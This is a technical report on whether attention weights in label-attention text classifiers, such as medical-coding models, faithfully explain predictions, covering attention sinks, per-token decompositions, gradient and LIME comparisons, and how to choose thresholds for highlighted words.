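Each connection's importance score was its attention weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's error to that weight, summed over the heads. In early layers of GPT2-XL, the connections from the label words to their examples scored high. In later layers, those from the answer position to the label words scored highest. Both usually exceeded the average for all other connections, but an average over so many connections could hide a few important words in the new text.

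The researchers then blocked attention from the label words to earlier text. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Doing the same to random other words also had little effect. They next tested whether attention from the answer position to each label word predicted which label the model would choose. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attention in the later layers scored nearly 0.8. This is a strong association, but attention to a label word could also rise because the model is already likely to choose that label.

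The researchers also used four additional examples per class to learn a multiplier for the attention to each label word. This raised the average accuracy of GPT2-XL from 51.90 to 68.64 per cent, whereas putting the additional examples into the prompt lowered it to 46.87 per cent. Changing the attention weights can therefore change the answers. But the multipliers act like a fixed bonus or penalty for each label, as the researchers' comparison with logistic regression implies. Part of the gain may come from correcting a general preference for some labels, and that part would be little evidence of how information flows.

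Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the effect of examples with misleading labels. One task was to read a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", each of the six models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, labelled at most 12 per cent of the dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they scored 51 to 86 per cent. In another test, the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

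These results fit the idea that the answer position reads the label words, but such attention may mean that the model is copying from the available answers, whatever the new text contains. Liu also argues that the 2023 account does not predict the change between the middle and upper layers. In a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, the middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly all the dog descriptions, but the upper layers favoured it for none when all the examples had the label "cat". The figure also fell with balanced labels, to 49 per cent, so the upper layers lost much of the correct answer even without misleading labels.

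In such prompts, the answer position's attention is of limited use for finding which words of a new film review mattered. In the later layers, much of it can go to the word "Positive" in an example rather than to words in the review. Attention from the label words in the examples does not help either, because those words come before the new review and cannot attend to it.

### Choosing a layer, a head and a position

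SCX uses a decoder with 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, so a label token has 448 attention weights for each word it can attend to.

The best layer to take attention scores from depends on how the model uses the result of the attention. When Wang and colleagues blocked the label words in the last five layers, the answers hardly changed, so a label's row of attention scores from those layers would describe a step that had little effect on the output. In GLiClass, the label's final vector goes directly into the classification score, so the last layers are more relevant, but the vectors there also contain more information from other tokens.

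Users can average the attention scores over heads, take the maximum or select one head. Yuan and colleagues use the last attention layer of the decoder and select the head that matters most for the predicted label. In the sentiment example by Lopardo and colleagues, the average and the maximum both rank "popular" first, so switching between them did not remove the disagreement with other methods.

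Liu's experiments suggest that a plain average can include many irrelevant heads. In a model with 128 heads, copying the outputs of just four heads from a run with balanced labels into a run with misleading ones restored 88 per cent of the lost probability. But switching off heads that a related analysis had identified as important did not remove the problem, so other heads could apparently produce the same effect. Even the most important head may therefore give an incomplete explanation. Researchers can also use data to learn how to combine the heads.

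When a label name has several tokens, we must also choose which tokens' attention rows to use. Wang and colleagues used only the first piece of the label "Abbreviation", and Opir also represents each label by its first token. This is risky in a decoder, because the first token of "Essential hypertension" cannot attend to the second, so its row would be the same for "Essential tremor" in the same position. The last token can attend to the whole name. In an encoder, every token of the name can attend to the others, so averaging their rows is reasonable, and the average still sums to one.

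The same problem arises when a decoder generates its answer. If the classes are "very positive" and "very negative", the last token of the prompt produces only "very". The model chooses between the classes one step later, when "very" is the newest token, so a highlight for that choice should use the attention row for "very".

An encoder with a fixed set of classes often predicts the class from a special token that stands for the whole text, so Lopardo and colleagues use only that token's row of the attention matrix. In *Fantastic Labels and Where to Find Them*, Papucci, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta compared such a token, the one that marks the end of the text, with an added label word. They took Italian forum posts on 11 topics and added the topic's name to the end of each post. They then found which word in the post contributed most to the vector of the topic's name, and which contributed most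 to the vector of the end token. To measure a word's contribution, they removed its information within the attention step and checked how much the name's or end token's vector changed.

Papucci and colleagues wanted better names for the classes, so they ranked the words and trained a model on each set of names. For the end token, higher-ranked names tended to give better accuracy, with a correlation of 0.31 between rank and accuracy over 100 models. For the added label word, they found almost no correlation, but they trained only ten models. They suggest that the label word looked out of place at the end of a post. Unlike GLiClass, their encoder was not trained on texts with class names attached, so the result is mainly a reason not to add label words to an ordinary encoder just to obtain attention scores.

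### Attention sinks

A token's attention weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the text is useful to that token. Transformers often put the surplus weight on a token with little meaning, such as the first token of the input, a special token or a punctuation mark. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In a decoder, the first token is a likely sink because all later tokens can attend to it. If a prompt starts with the list of classes, the first class name may get a large weight because of its position. Changing the order of the classes is a simple way to check this.

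If the sink stays in the display, it can take the strongest colour and make all the words look pale. Many users would therefore drop it and divide the remaining weights by their total so that they sum to one again. Suppose a model gives these weights to "admitted with hypertension" for two labels:

| Label | First token | admitted | with | hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
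| Ankle fracture | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

After rescaling, the weights are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 for both labels. "Hypertension" now looks like equally strong evidence for high blood pressure and for a broken ankle. The ranking of the words within each row is still correct, but the weights no longer show that one label hardly attended to the text.

Rescaling can also change the ranking when there are several heads. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the sink, 0.09 to "fever" and 0.01 to "cough", while another gives 0.20 to the sink, 0.24 to "fever" and 0.56 to "cough". Averaging the heads before dropping the sink ranks "cough" first, 0.63 to 0.37 after rescaling. Rescaling each head before averaging ranks "fever" first, 0.60 to 0.40, because the first head, which gave the two words only 0.10 of its attention, now counts as much as the second.

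A special token with a large weight can carry useful information. The end token in the experiment by Papucci and colleagues appears to have collected such information from the post, so dropping a token like this from another token's row could remove an indirect connection between that other token and the words. Software that drops special tokens should therefore show how much weight it removed for each label, and should average over heads before it rescales.

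## How a word's score differs from its effect on the decision

Once a user has chosen a layer, a head and a way to handle special tokens, each token has one attention weight for a label. CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD then do little more than average the hidden vectors using these weights and compare the result with the label's output vector. These steps are simple enough that the user can calculate exactly how much each token's hidden vector adds to the output score.

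### The output score as a sum over tokens

For one label, let aⱼ be the attention weight of token j, hⱼ its hidden vector, w the output vector and b the fixed offset. The output score z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability, is

z = b + w · (Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ) = b + Σⱼ aⱼ (w · hⱼ)

Token j contributes aⱼ (w · hⱼ) to the output, so its attention weight, aⱼ, is only one of two factors. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) use the same decomposition for a model that classifies texts as positive or negative, and call w · hⱼ the token's polarity score. Because the attention weight is never negative, the sign of the polarity score determines whether a token raises or lowers the output.

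Suppose a classifier reads "no chest pain" and must decide whether to assign the label "chest pain". The numbers below are invented, and the offset is −1.

| Token | Attention weight | Polarity score | Contribution | Output score without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.15 | −6 | −0.90 | 0.71 |
| chest | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| pain | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | −2.63 |

The contributions sum to 0.55, so the output score is −0.45 and the probability is 0.39. This is below the decision threshold of 0.5, so the classifier correctly leaves the label out. Highlighting the words by attention weight would show "pain" in the strongest colour and "no" in the faintest, which would look like an explanation for assigning the label.

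For the last column, I removed one token at a time, kept the other hidden vectors fixed, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one.

Without "no", the weights of "chest" and "pain" become 0.29 and 0.71. The output score rises to 0.71, and the probability rises to 0.67. Removing "no", the token with the lowest weight, therefore reverses the decision, while removing "chest", which has a higher weight, hardly changes the score.

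Removing "no" raises the score by 1.16, although its contribution was only −0.90, because the other tokens take over its weight. If S is the weighted average of the polarity scores (0.55 here), removing token j changes the output score by

aⱼ (S − w · hⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

A token's effect on the output depends on how far its polarity score lies from the text's average. If the average is 1.5, a token with a score of 1 contributes positively, but removing it would raise the output.

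The sign of a contribution also depends on how the model splits the score between the tokens and the offset. Because the weights sum to one, adding the offset to every polarity score instead of to the total gives the same output. The polarity scores in the example would then be −7, 0 and 1, and "chest" would contribute nothing. Each adjusted score is the output that hidden vector would produce on its own, and the score for the whole text is their weighted average.

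*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) requires the size of each score in a faithful explanation to match the input's importance, and its sign to match the direction of the input's effect. In its tests, methods that give only positive scores, such as raw attention, did worst at matching the direction, while combining attention with gradients largely reduced the problem. For a medical coder, the error matters most when the classifier assigns a code despite evidence against it, because highlighting can make that evidence look like a reason for the code.

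### Hidden vectors contain information from other words

The decomposition is exact for hidden vectors, but not for words. The example removed "no" and kept the vectors of "chest" and "pain" fixed. In a real model, those vectors would usually change too, because each one also depends on the surrounding text.

Suppose the network has already built the negation into the vectors of the other two words, so that the polarity scores are 0 for "no", −1 for "chest" and −3 for "pain". With the same weights and offset, the output score is −3.05 and the probability is 0.05. "Pain" has both the largest weight and the most negative contribution, while "no" contributes nothing, although it made the other scores negative. Multiplying the weight by the polarity score gives the correct sign for the vector at "pain", but doesn't identify "no" as the word responsible.

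In a medical coding case from *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), label attention highlighted the word "and" for code 998.59, a postoperative wound infection. The researchers argue that the hidden vector at "and" contained information about a wound that had failed to heal, though a coder would probably dismiss the highlight as an error.

To look for such information, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden vectors of a PLM-ICD model. This is a small network that approximates each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set:

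x ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ gᵢ

Here x is the hidden vector, c is a fixed offset, gᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in this token. There are 6,144 features. Training penalises the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

The researchers then linked each feature to words and codes. They listed the tokens in which it was strongest, then subtracted fᵢ gᵢ from the hidden vectors and recorded which codes lost the most probability. One feature was strongest in tokens such as "depression" and "psychiatric" and was linked mainly to codes for depression.

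Their main test used 12,891 cases in which label attention had marked a stop word, a common word such as "and" or "of", as highly relevant to a code. For each case, they took the strongest features in the stop word's vector and the ten codes most closely linked to each feature. A case counted as a success if the original code was on any of these lists. The autoencoder succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent when each number in the hidden vector was treated as a feature and 37 per cent for random features.

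This result supports the idea that hidden vectors at stop words contain information about specific codes, so a highlight on "and" need not be random. But the measure is lenient because it counts the strongest 3.5 per cent of features, which allows the autoencoder up to 215 lists of ten codes for each stop word. Counts in another of the paper's tests imply that the comparison methods had only about 770 features, and therefore about 27 lists, so the autoencoder had many more chances to include the right code.

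The cut-off seems to matter too. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues counted only the strongest 1 per cent of features. The method that treats each number as a feature succeeded in 33 per cent of cases in that version and 61 per cent in the later one. Better training can't explain the difference, because this method involves no training.

A success also doesn't mean that a person could understand the feature. In a separate test, a physician and a medical trainee saw the four tokens in which a feature was strongest and one random token, and tried to pick out the random one. They succeeded in 49 per cent of 100 trials for the autoencoder and 44 per cent for random features. Guessing would succeed in 20 per cent. An early version of the wound-healing feature was almost equally strong in "dehiscence" (the reopening of a wound), "and", "first", "wound" and "sex".

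The test also doesn't trace the information in the hidden vector for "and" back to the words it came from. Removing the hidden vectors of all highlighted tokens lowered the probability of the most likely code by 0.83 on average, so those positions clearly mattered to the output. However, the researchers removed the vectors after the transformer had mixed information between words. Deleting "and" from the note and running the model again could have a much smaller effect, because the same information might collect at another token.

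### Attention weights for labels that do not apply

Softmax produces a full set of weights even for a label unrelated to the text. As a result, nearly all the sets that CAML computes for a typical note belong to codes that the hospital's coders did not assign.

Suppose the classifier for "chest pain" is given "sprained left ankle", with attention weights of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 and polarity scores of −3, −1 and −4. The output score is −4.4 and the probability is about 0.01, but "ankle" has the same weight as "pain" had in the first example. The probability is low because of the polarity scores and the offset, and an attention highlight shows neither.

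Sun and Lu found a real case in a collection of film-review sentences. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative raw scores, but "progress" scored somewhat higher than the others, so it received the largest attention weight even though it was about equally common in positive and negative reviews. They therefore recommend studying raw scores, which in their model measure a word's importance across the whole collection, whereas attention weights only compare the words within one text.

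Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the weights unchanged, so training doesn't directly push the scores of irrelevant words toward zero. To judge whether a raw score is high, a developer would need to compare it with scores for the same label in other notes.

Software that highlights words only for assigned codes hides most of these irrelevant weights, but not all. A code that applies to most of a hospital's patients might have an offset of +1. Even if the contributions from a note summed to zero, the classifier would assign the code with a probability of 0.73. The user would then see highlighted words for a decision that came from the offset.

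### What gradients and LIME measure

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for other explanation methods in a model with a single attention layer, so these methods can be compared with attention weights term by term. Their model classifies film reviews and averages the outputs of several heads. Within each head, a token's contribution is again its attention weight multiplied by a number that can be positive or negative.

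A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a token's vector. For the label-attention classifier in this section, with u as the label's attention vector and raw scores u · hⱼ, the same kind of calculation gives

gradient for token j = aⱼ [w + (w · hⱼ − S) u]

The first term, w, reflects the change in the token's polarity score. The second reflects the change in its attention weight, which matters more when the token's polarity score is far from the average S. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so some correlation between gradients and attention weights is built into the model. But the gradient also includes the output vector w, which is not part of the attention weights.

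In the altered texts that LIME uses, a placeholder for unknown words replaces random words of the original. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of a word in a one-head model is approximately

1.5 × (contribution of the word − contribution of the placeholder in the same position)

If the last layer cancels a word's vector, the word's polarity score is zero and its attention weight has no influence on this formula, however large that weight is. The formula also shows that LIME is limited by its dependence on the placeholder, since a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a score near zero. The proof requires every word to be different, but the formula also matched LIME's results well on real reviews with repeated words.

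Their example of disagreement between methods was the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The decomposition shows how attention could rank "popular" first when the other methods did not, since a word with a smaller attention weight can have a larger effect if its polarity score is further from zero. Like attention, two of the gradient methods in the comparison never give negative scores, because they measure only the length of the gradient.

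Gradient times input can show the direction of an effect, but that direction can be wrong. In the "no chest pain" example, raw scores of 0, 0.51 and 1.39 would produce the stated attention weights, and gradient times input would give "no" a score of −0.90. If all three raw scores were one lower, the attention weights, contributions and output would stay the same, but the gradient-times-input score for "no" would change to +0.08.

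The formulas by Lopardo and colleagues do not cover deeper models, but the researchers also tested a six-layer model on one review, which it classified as negative. The correlation between LIME scores and the average attention weights in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. In this review, attention moderately tracked the size of a word's effect but not its direction.

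### When weights rank contributions correctly

When two tokens both support a label, the one with the higher attention weight contributes more unless the other's polarity score is higher by a larger factor. For example, a token with ten times the weight of another contributes more unless the other's polarity score is more than ten times as high. The weights are certain to rank the tokens correctly if all polarity scores are positive and tokens with higher weights also have higher polarity scores, as with "chest" and "pain" in the first example. If some polarity scores are negative, the weights can at best rank the contributions by absolute size.

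In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer classifier with two classes. They assumed that each training text contains exactly one informative word, which occurs only in texts of one class, and that all other words are equally common in both. Under further technical conditions, they proved that if the attention vector settles on a direction during training, the informative word gets the highest weight in its text, whichever class it indicates. Other words can tie with it unless the data meet an additional condition.

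The researchers found a similar pattern in IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, where the assumption about informative words does not hold. Raw scores were higher for words that were much more common in one class, regardless of which class, while polarity scores also reflected which class that was. The pattern persisted in a two-layer model. However, the researchers had removed stop words, which usually include "no" and "not", so the experiment provides little evidence about negation.

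The pattern also depends on settings that barely affect accuracy. Sun and Lu divided the raw scores by a scaling factor before the softmax. With a factor of 10, both positive and negative words generally had higher raw scores than neutral ones. With a factor of 100, positive words in the film-review sentences scored lower than neutral words, but accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 81.2 per cent. The polarity scores still separated the classes, and the model averaged them with nearly equal attention weights. A developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the weights had stopped identifying important words.

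Sun and Lu traced this change to the dot product of the attention vector and the output vector. When it is far from zero and the scaling factor is large, training pushes the raw scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions. A penalty that kept the dot product small made the raw scores easier to interpret but did not noticeably improve accuracy, so training for accuracy alone does little to favor interpretable weights.

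Designers can instead connect the two vectors deliberately. *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018) describes a model that predicts a label for each word and uses these predictions as attention weights. When classifying a sentence as positive or not, the model gives more weight to the words it has labeled positive. This brings the ranking of words by weight closer to their ranking by how much they support the label.

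But such a design can leave evidence against a label with almost no effect. If the classifier in the first example also used its output vector as its attention vector, the raw scores would equal the polarity scores of −6, 1 and 2. The attention weights would be 0.0002 for "no", 0.27 for "chest" and 0.73 for "pain". These weights rank the two supporting words correctly, but the probability of "chest pain" would rise to 0.67. The classifier would assign the label to a patient without chest pain, unless earlier layers had encoded the negation in the vectors of "chest" and "pain".

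## Choosing the threshold for highlighted words

Even when attention weights rank the words correctly, software still has to decide how many words to highlight. The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff, which highlights token j if

aⱼ ≥ τ

where τ is the highlight threshold. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, mention an earlier study that used a cutoff of 0.1 for word scores. They object that such scores tend to be lower in longer sentences. With attention weights, the softmax makes this problem severe.

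### Length and repetition

Suppose one token has a raw score 4 above all the others, which are equal. In a text of n tokens, its attention weight is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + n − 1)

This gives a weight of 0.74 for a text of 20 tokens and 0.027 for one of 2,000. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore highlights the token only in the short text, although its lead over the other tokens is the same in both. To keep a weight of 0.74 in the long text, the token would need a lead of 8.7. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives that, in general, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the length of the text.

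Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest raw scores among n tokens differ by δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. They measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens, and it averaged 5.69 across all attention heads. In a head with that value, no token can have a weight above 0.074, so a cutoff of 0.1 would highlight nothing. In some heads δ was as high as 14.78, which allows a single token to take nearly all the attention. A cutoff that suits one head can therefore be useless for another, even on the same text.

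Repetition has a similar effect to length. If ten of the 20 tokens have the high raw score, each gets a weight of 0.098 and the cutoff of 0.1 highlights none of them, although together they have 98 per cent of the attention. In a hospital note that repeats a diagnosis many times, the best evidence can therefore go unhighlighted. Adding up the weights of identical words before applying the cutoff would fix this, but it would also combine "hypertension" as a diagnosis with "hypertension" after "no history of".

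### Rules that adapt to the text

The table below shows how many tokens each of six rules highlights in each of four invented texts. A "strong" token has a raw score 4 above the rest.

| Rule | Highlighted tokens | 1 strong of 20 | 1 strong of 2,000 | 10 strong of 20 | 20 equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | aⱼ ≥ 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top N | The 5 highest weights | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
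| Top p per cent | The highest 10 per cent of weights | 2 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of total weight | Smallest set whose weights sum to at least 0.5 | 1 | 974 | 6 | 10 |
| Multiple of uniform weight | aⱼ ≥ 5/n | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean plus standard deviations | aⱼ > mean + 1.5 standard deviations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A good rule would highlight 1, 1, 10 and 0 tokens, and none of the six does so at these settings.

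Showing the top N tokens keeps the display short and lets researchers compare methods on equal numbers of words. But it highlights N tokens even when fewer matter. In the texts with one strong token, four of the five highlighted tokens are no better than the ones left out. Repeated words can also crowd out other evidence. For example, five mentions of "hypertension" can take all five places and exclude a drug name that also mattered. Showing the top p per cent adapts to the text's length but assumes that longer texts contain more evidence. In the 2,000-token text, 199 of the 200 highlighted tokens are irrelevant.

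One rule is to highlight the smallest set of tokens that reaches a given share of the total weight. The user then knows how much of the attention the display leaves out. This works well when a few tokens have most of the weight. In the long text, however, the 1,999 weak tokens together have 97 per cent of the weight, so the rule has to highlight 973 of them to reach one half.

If all raw scores were equal, each of the n tokens would get the uniform weight, 1/n. The strong token has 15 times this weight in a text of 20 tokens and 53 times in a text of 2,000, so a cutoff of five times the uniform weight selects it in both texts. The rule fails when many tokens share the attention, because at most one fifth of the tokens can have five times the uniform weight, and none can in a text of four tokens.

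Attention weights sum to one, so their mean in a sentence of n tokens is 1/n. Adding a number of standard deviations to the mean makes the cutoff depend on how much the weights vary. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018) used a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for gradient scores, which have no natural cutoff. This rule can highlight a word even when all scores in a sentence are very similar, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. Rei and Søgaard expected it to highlight nothing in that case. If 19 of 20 tokens have equal weights and the other token's weight is 0.0001 higher, that token is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule highlights it.

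Their results show that a threshold can highlight many wrong words even when the scores rank words reasonably well. They trained a model to recognise sentences that express uncertainty, then tested whether its word scores could identify the words marked as expressing it, such as "may". Gradient scores reached 80 per cent on mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank marked words above the others and needs no cutoff. With the 1.5 rule, the highlights included 71 per cent of the marked words, but only 9 per cent of the highlighted words were marked. This is probably because most sentences in scientific papers contain no such words, while the rule finds outliers in nearly any sentence.

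Kamp and colleagues propose highlighting peaks, which are tokens that score above the mean and above both neighbours. They tested this rule on pairs of sentences, 21 tokens long on average, in which people had marked about four words that explain how the sentences relate. The number of peaks was similar, averaging 4.5 for one scoring method and 7.3 for another. But the rule can highlight only one word of "chest pain", because two neighbours cannot both be peaks. It may also highlight too many words in long notes. If scores varied at random, about a third of the tokens would exceed both neighbours, or more than 600 in a note of 2,000 tokens.

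### Thresholds on scores before normalisation

Rei and Søgaard argue that softmax is a poor basis for highlighting because a sentence can contain several relevant words or none. Their model passes each raw score through a sigmoid, which gives every token a number between zero and one regardless of the other tokens. The model divides these numbers by their total to get attention weights, but it applies the highlighting cutoff of 0.5 to the numbers before division.

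A sigmoid alone doesn't make 0.5 the right cutoff. Rei and Søgaard therefore added two penalties during training. One pushes the lowest score in each sentence towards zero. The other pushes the highest score towards one if the sentence has the label and towards zero if it does not. With these penalties, 77 per cent of the highlighted words were marked, and the highlights included 70 per cent of all marked words.

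The same cutoff did not always work for a different network. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, replaced the original LSTM with RoBERTa, a transformer. In one of their examples, every word scored 0.99, so a cutoff of 0.5 would highlight the whole sentence. They suggest that the transformer had already spread the information over all the tokens. Squaring the scores before dividing by their total encouraged the model to concentrate on fewer words, and it then ranked words better than the LSTM did. At a cutoff of 0.5, its highlights matched the marked words better than the LSTM's for grammatical errors in essays, but less well for words that express uncertainty. On long texts, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, found that the method did significantly worse with Longformer,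 a transformer for long documents, and that processing each sentence separately with RoBERTa gave better highlights.

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, added a rescaling step. Their model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They highlight token j if

tanh(ãⱼ) ≥ τ

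The paper describes this as a threshold on attention weights, but ãⱼ in its formula is the raw score, before the model normalises the scores to sum to one.

Tanh always increases with its input, so applying it to the scores changes the value of the cutoff but not the order of the tokens. A cutoff of 0.5 after the tanh selects exactly the tokens with a raw score of at least 0.55. The exception is that a cutoff can no longer separate scores above about 9, because tanh rounds them to exactly one at ordinary computer precision. The rescaling makes it easier to search for a cutoff, because all useful values lie between zero and one. Using raw scores makes a larger difference than applying tanh, because irrelevant words elsewhere in the text do not automatically lower them.

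The resulting highlights were poor. Thorne and colleagues measured an F1, here for highlighted words instead of assigned codes, of 20 per cent for the first sentence of each pair and 40 per cent for the second. Their figures imply that highlighting every word would have scored about 31 and 52 per cent. Adding training penalties similar to those of Rei and Søgaard, and another penalty for spreading attention evenly, raised F1 to 22 and 58 per cent. LIME reached 54 and 62 per cent on the original model, but took 64 seconds per pair instead of 0.01.

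### Cutoffs for cosine similarity

Cosine similarities don't sum to one, so they don't shrink as a text gets longer, as softmax weights do. A fixed cutoff can therefore work within one model, but a developer cannot reuse it for another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models that turn sentences into vectors, using the same 1,379 sentence pairs. All six ranked the pairs in much the same order as human raters, but a cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of the pairs with one model and 84.5 per cent with another.

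A few entries of two vectors can dominate their cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found this for the hidden vectors of transformers, in which any two tokens tend to look similar. Likewise, a label vector that points in the same general direction as most hidden vectors has a high cosine with nearly every word. A developer can allow for this by comparing a word's cosine with the cosines between the same label and words in texts where the label doesn't apply. Even so, a cutoff that only 1 per cent of words in such texts exceed would highlight about 20 words in a 2,000-word note to which the label doesn't apply.

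Tacheny corrects each model's cosines by fitting an increasing function that converts them into human similarity ratings. Before the correction, 29 to 73 per cent of the sentence pairs scoring above 0.8 were truly similar, depending on the model. Afterwards, the range was 79 to 86 per cent across all six models. But the converted values were too low on two other collections, whose raters had followed different instructions. A developer who wants to highlight words for a label would need ratings of word-label pairs, because ratings of sentence pairs don't measure the relation between a word and a label.

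There is also a more basic objection, which concerns the ranking as well as the cutoff. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that when a model learns from dot products, the cosines between its vectors can be arbitrary. The label vector (1, 2) and the tokens "admitted" and "hypertension" from the start of this report illustrate the problem. Dividing the first entry of every token's vector by 10 and multiplying the label's first entry by 10 leaves all dot products unchanged:

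| Token | Original vector | Rescaled vector | Raw score in both cases | Original cosine | Rescaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admitted | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| hypertension | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

If the output vector's first entry also grows tenfold, the classifier's predictions stay the same, but the cosines now rank "admitted" far above "hypertension". Steck and colleagues proved their result for simple linear models and expect similar problems in deeper ones. Some training penalties prevent such rescaling, but it is not yet known whether the cosines then reflect meaning.

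Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. Scaling the vectors to length one during training removes this freedom, but scaling them afterwards does not help. The two positions are compatible and lead to the same advice for highlighting. LEAM compares words and labels by cosine during training, so the objection does not apply to its cosines. CAML learns from dot products, so cosines computed from its vectors afterwards are not guaranteed to be meaningful.

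### Colour scales and empty highlights

A display can also apply a threshold without anyone having chosen one. Suppose the software gives the highest weight in each text the strongest colour and scales the others in proportion. The colour strength of token j is then

aⱼ / a_max = e^(sⱼ − s_max)

where s is the raw score. A word whose raw score is 2.3 below the highest gets a tenth of the full colour. If users cannot see such a pale tint, that is the real highlight threshold.

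This scaling solves the problems of length and repetition. In the four invented texts, 1, 1, 10 and 20 tokens would get at least half of the full colour. However, no token stands out in the last text, and the display still colours all 20. The scaling also gives some word the strongest colour for every label, even a label with a probability of 0.01. Scaling from the lowest weight to the highest is even riskier, because it can show a difference of 0.0001 as the contrast between white and dark red. Printing the label's probability and the unscaled weights next to the text would let users notice these problems.

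Sometimes no words should be highlighted, because the text contains nothing about the label or because the classifier assigned the label due to a high offset. In the data that Thorne and colleagues used, people marked no words in the first sentence when the relation between the two sentences was neutral. Rules that show the top N tokens, the top p per cent or a share of the total weight cannot leave a text without highlights.

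An empty highlight can also be a useful warning. Beckh and colleagues count it as a separate outcome, and found that models more often missed a correct code when they highlighted few words for it. Their scores combine attention with gradients. An empty highlight is harder to interpret with plain attention weights and a fixed cutoff, because a long note or a repeated diagnosis can also cause it.

### Tuning a cutoff on marked text

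If experts have marked evidence in some texts, a developer can choose the cutoff that reproduces their marks best. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the experts marked, and recall is the share of marked tokens that the software highlighted. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the experts marked 100 tokens in a set of notes, and the developer tries three cutoffs:

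| Cutoff | Highlighted tokens | Marked tokens among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

A threshold of 0.05 gives the best F1, but a medical coder who must not miss any evidence may prefer 0.02. The difference in F1 is also small enough that evaluating a few more notes could reverse it.

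The developer should choose the cutoff on notes that the model did not train on, then measure the result on a separate test set. Measuring it on the notes used to choose the cutoff would make the result look too good, because the best of many cutoffs partly fits chance patterns in those notes. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) followed this procedure for hospital records. The best cutoff was 0.06 where coders had marked just enough evidence for each code, but 0.02 where they had marked all of it. A tuned cutoff therefore depends on what the experts were told to mark, as well as on the model and the length of the texts. Tuning also makes the highlights more plausible to experts, but it does not make them reflect the model's reasoning more faithfully.

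Comparing scoring methods at a single cutoff can be misleading. Kamp and colleagues found that methods tend to agree more as N grows, which is inevitable because all of them eventually select the whole sentence. Their peak rule clearly improved the agreement of gradient times input with other methods compared with selecting only the highest-scoring word, but it did not improve on fixed values of N above five. Researchers can avoid relying on one cutoff by reporting precision and recall over a range of cutoffs, along with a ranking measure such as mean average precision. Li and colleagues also vary N when testing how attention highlights affect the predictions of coding models.

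### Attention that sets weights to zero

Designers can also build the threshold into the model. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, computes

aⱼ = max(sⱼ − t, 0)

and chooses t so that the weights sum to one. If one token has a raw score of 4 and the others have 0, then t is 3. The strong token gets a weight of one and the others get exactly zero, whether the text has 20 tokens or 2,000. With ten strong tokens, each gets 0.1. Highlighting every token with a weight above zero would therefore give the right result in all three cases. When all raw scores are equal, however, every token still gets a positive weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that a related family of functions can keep the same weights at any length, which softmax cannot do.

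Sparse weights make the display clearer, but the evidence that they explain the decision better is mixed. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) tested models on inputs in which only one part determines the label. With sparsemax, the share of cases in which that part's attention weight exceeded a threshold rose by more than 10 per cent. This is a good test of whether attention finds a known answer, but the inputs were much simpler than a hospital note, where the evidence can be spread over several sentences.

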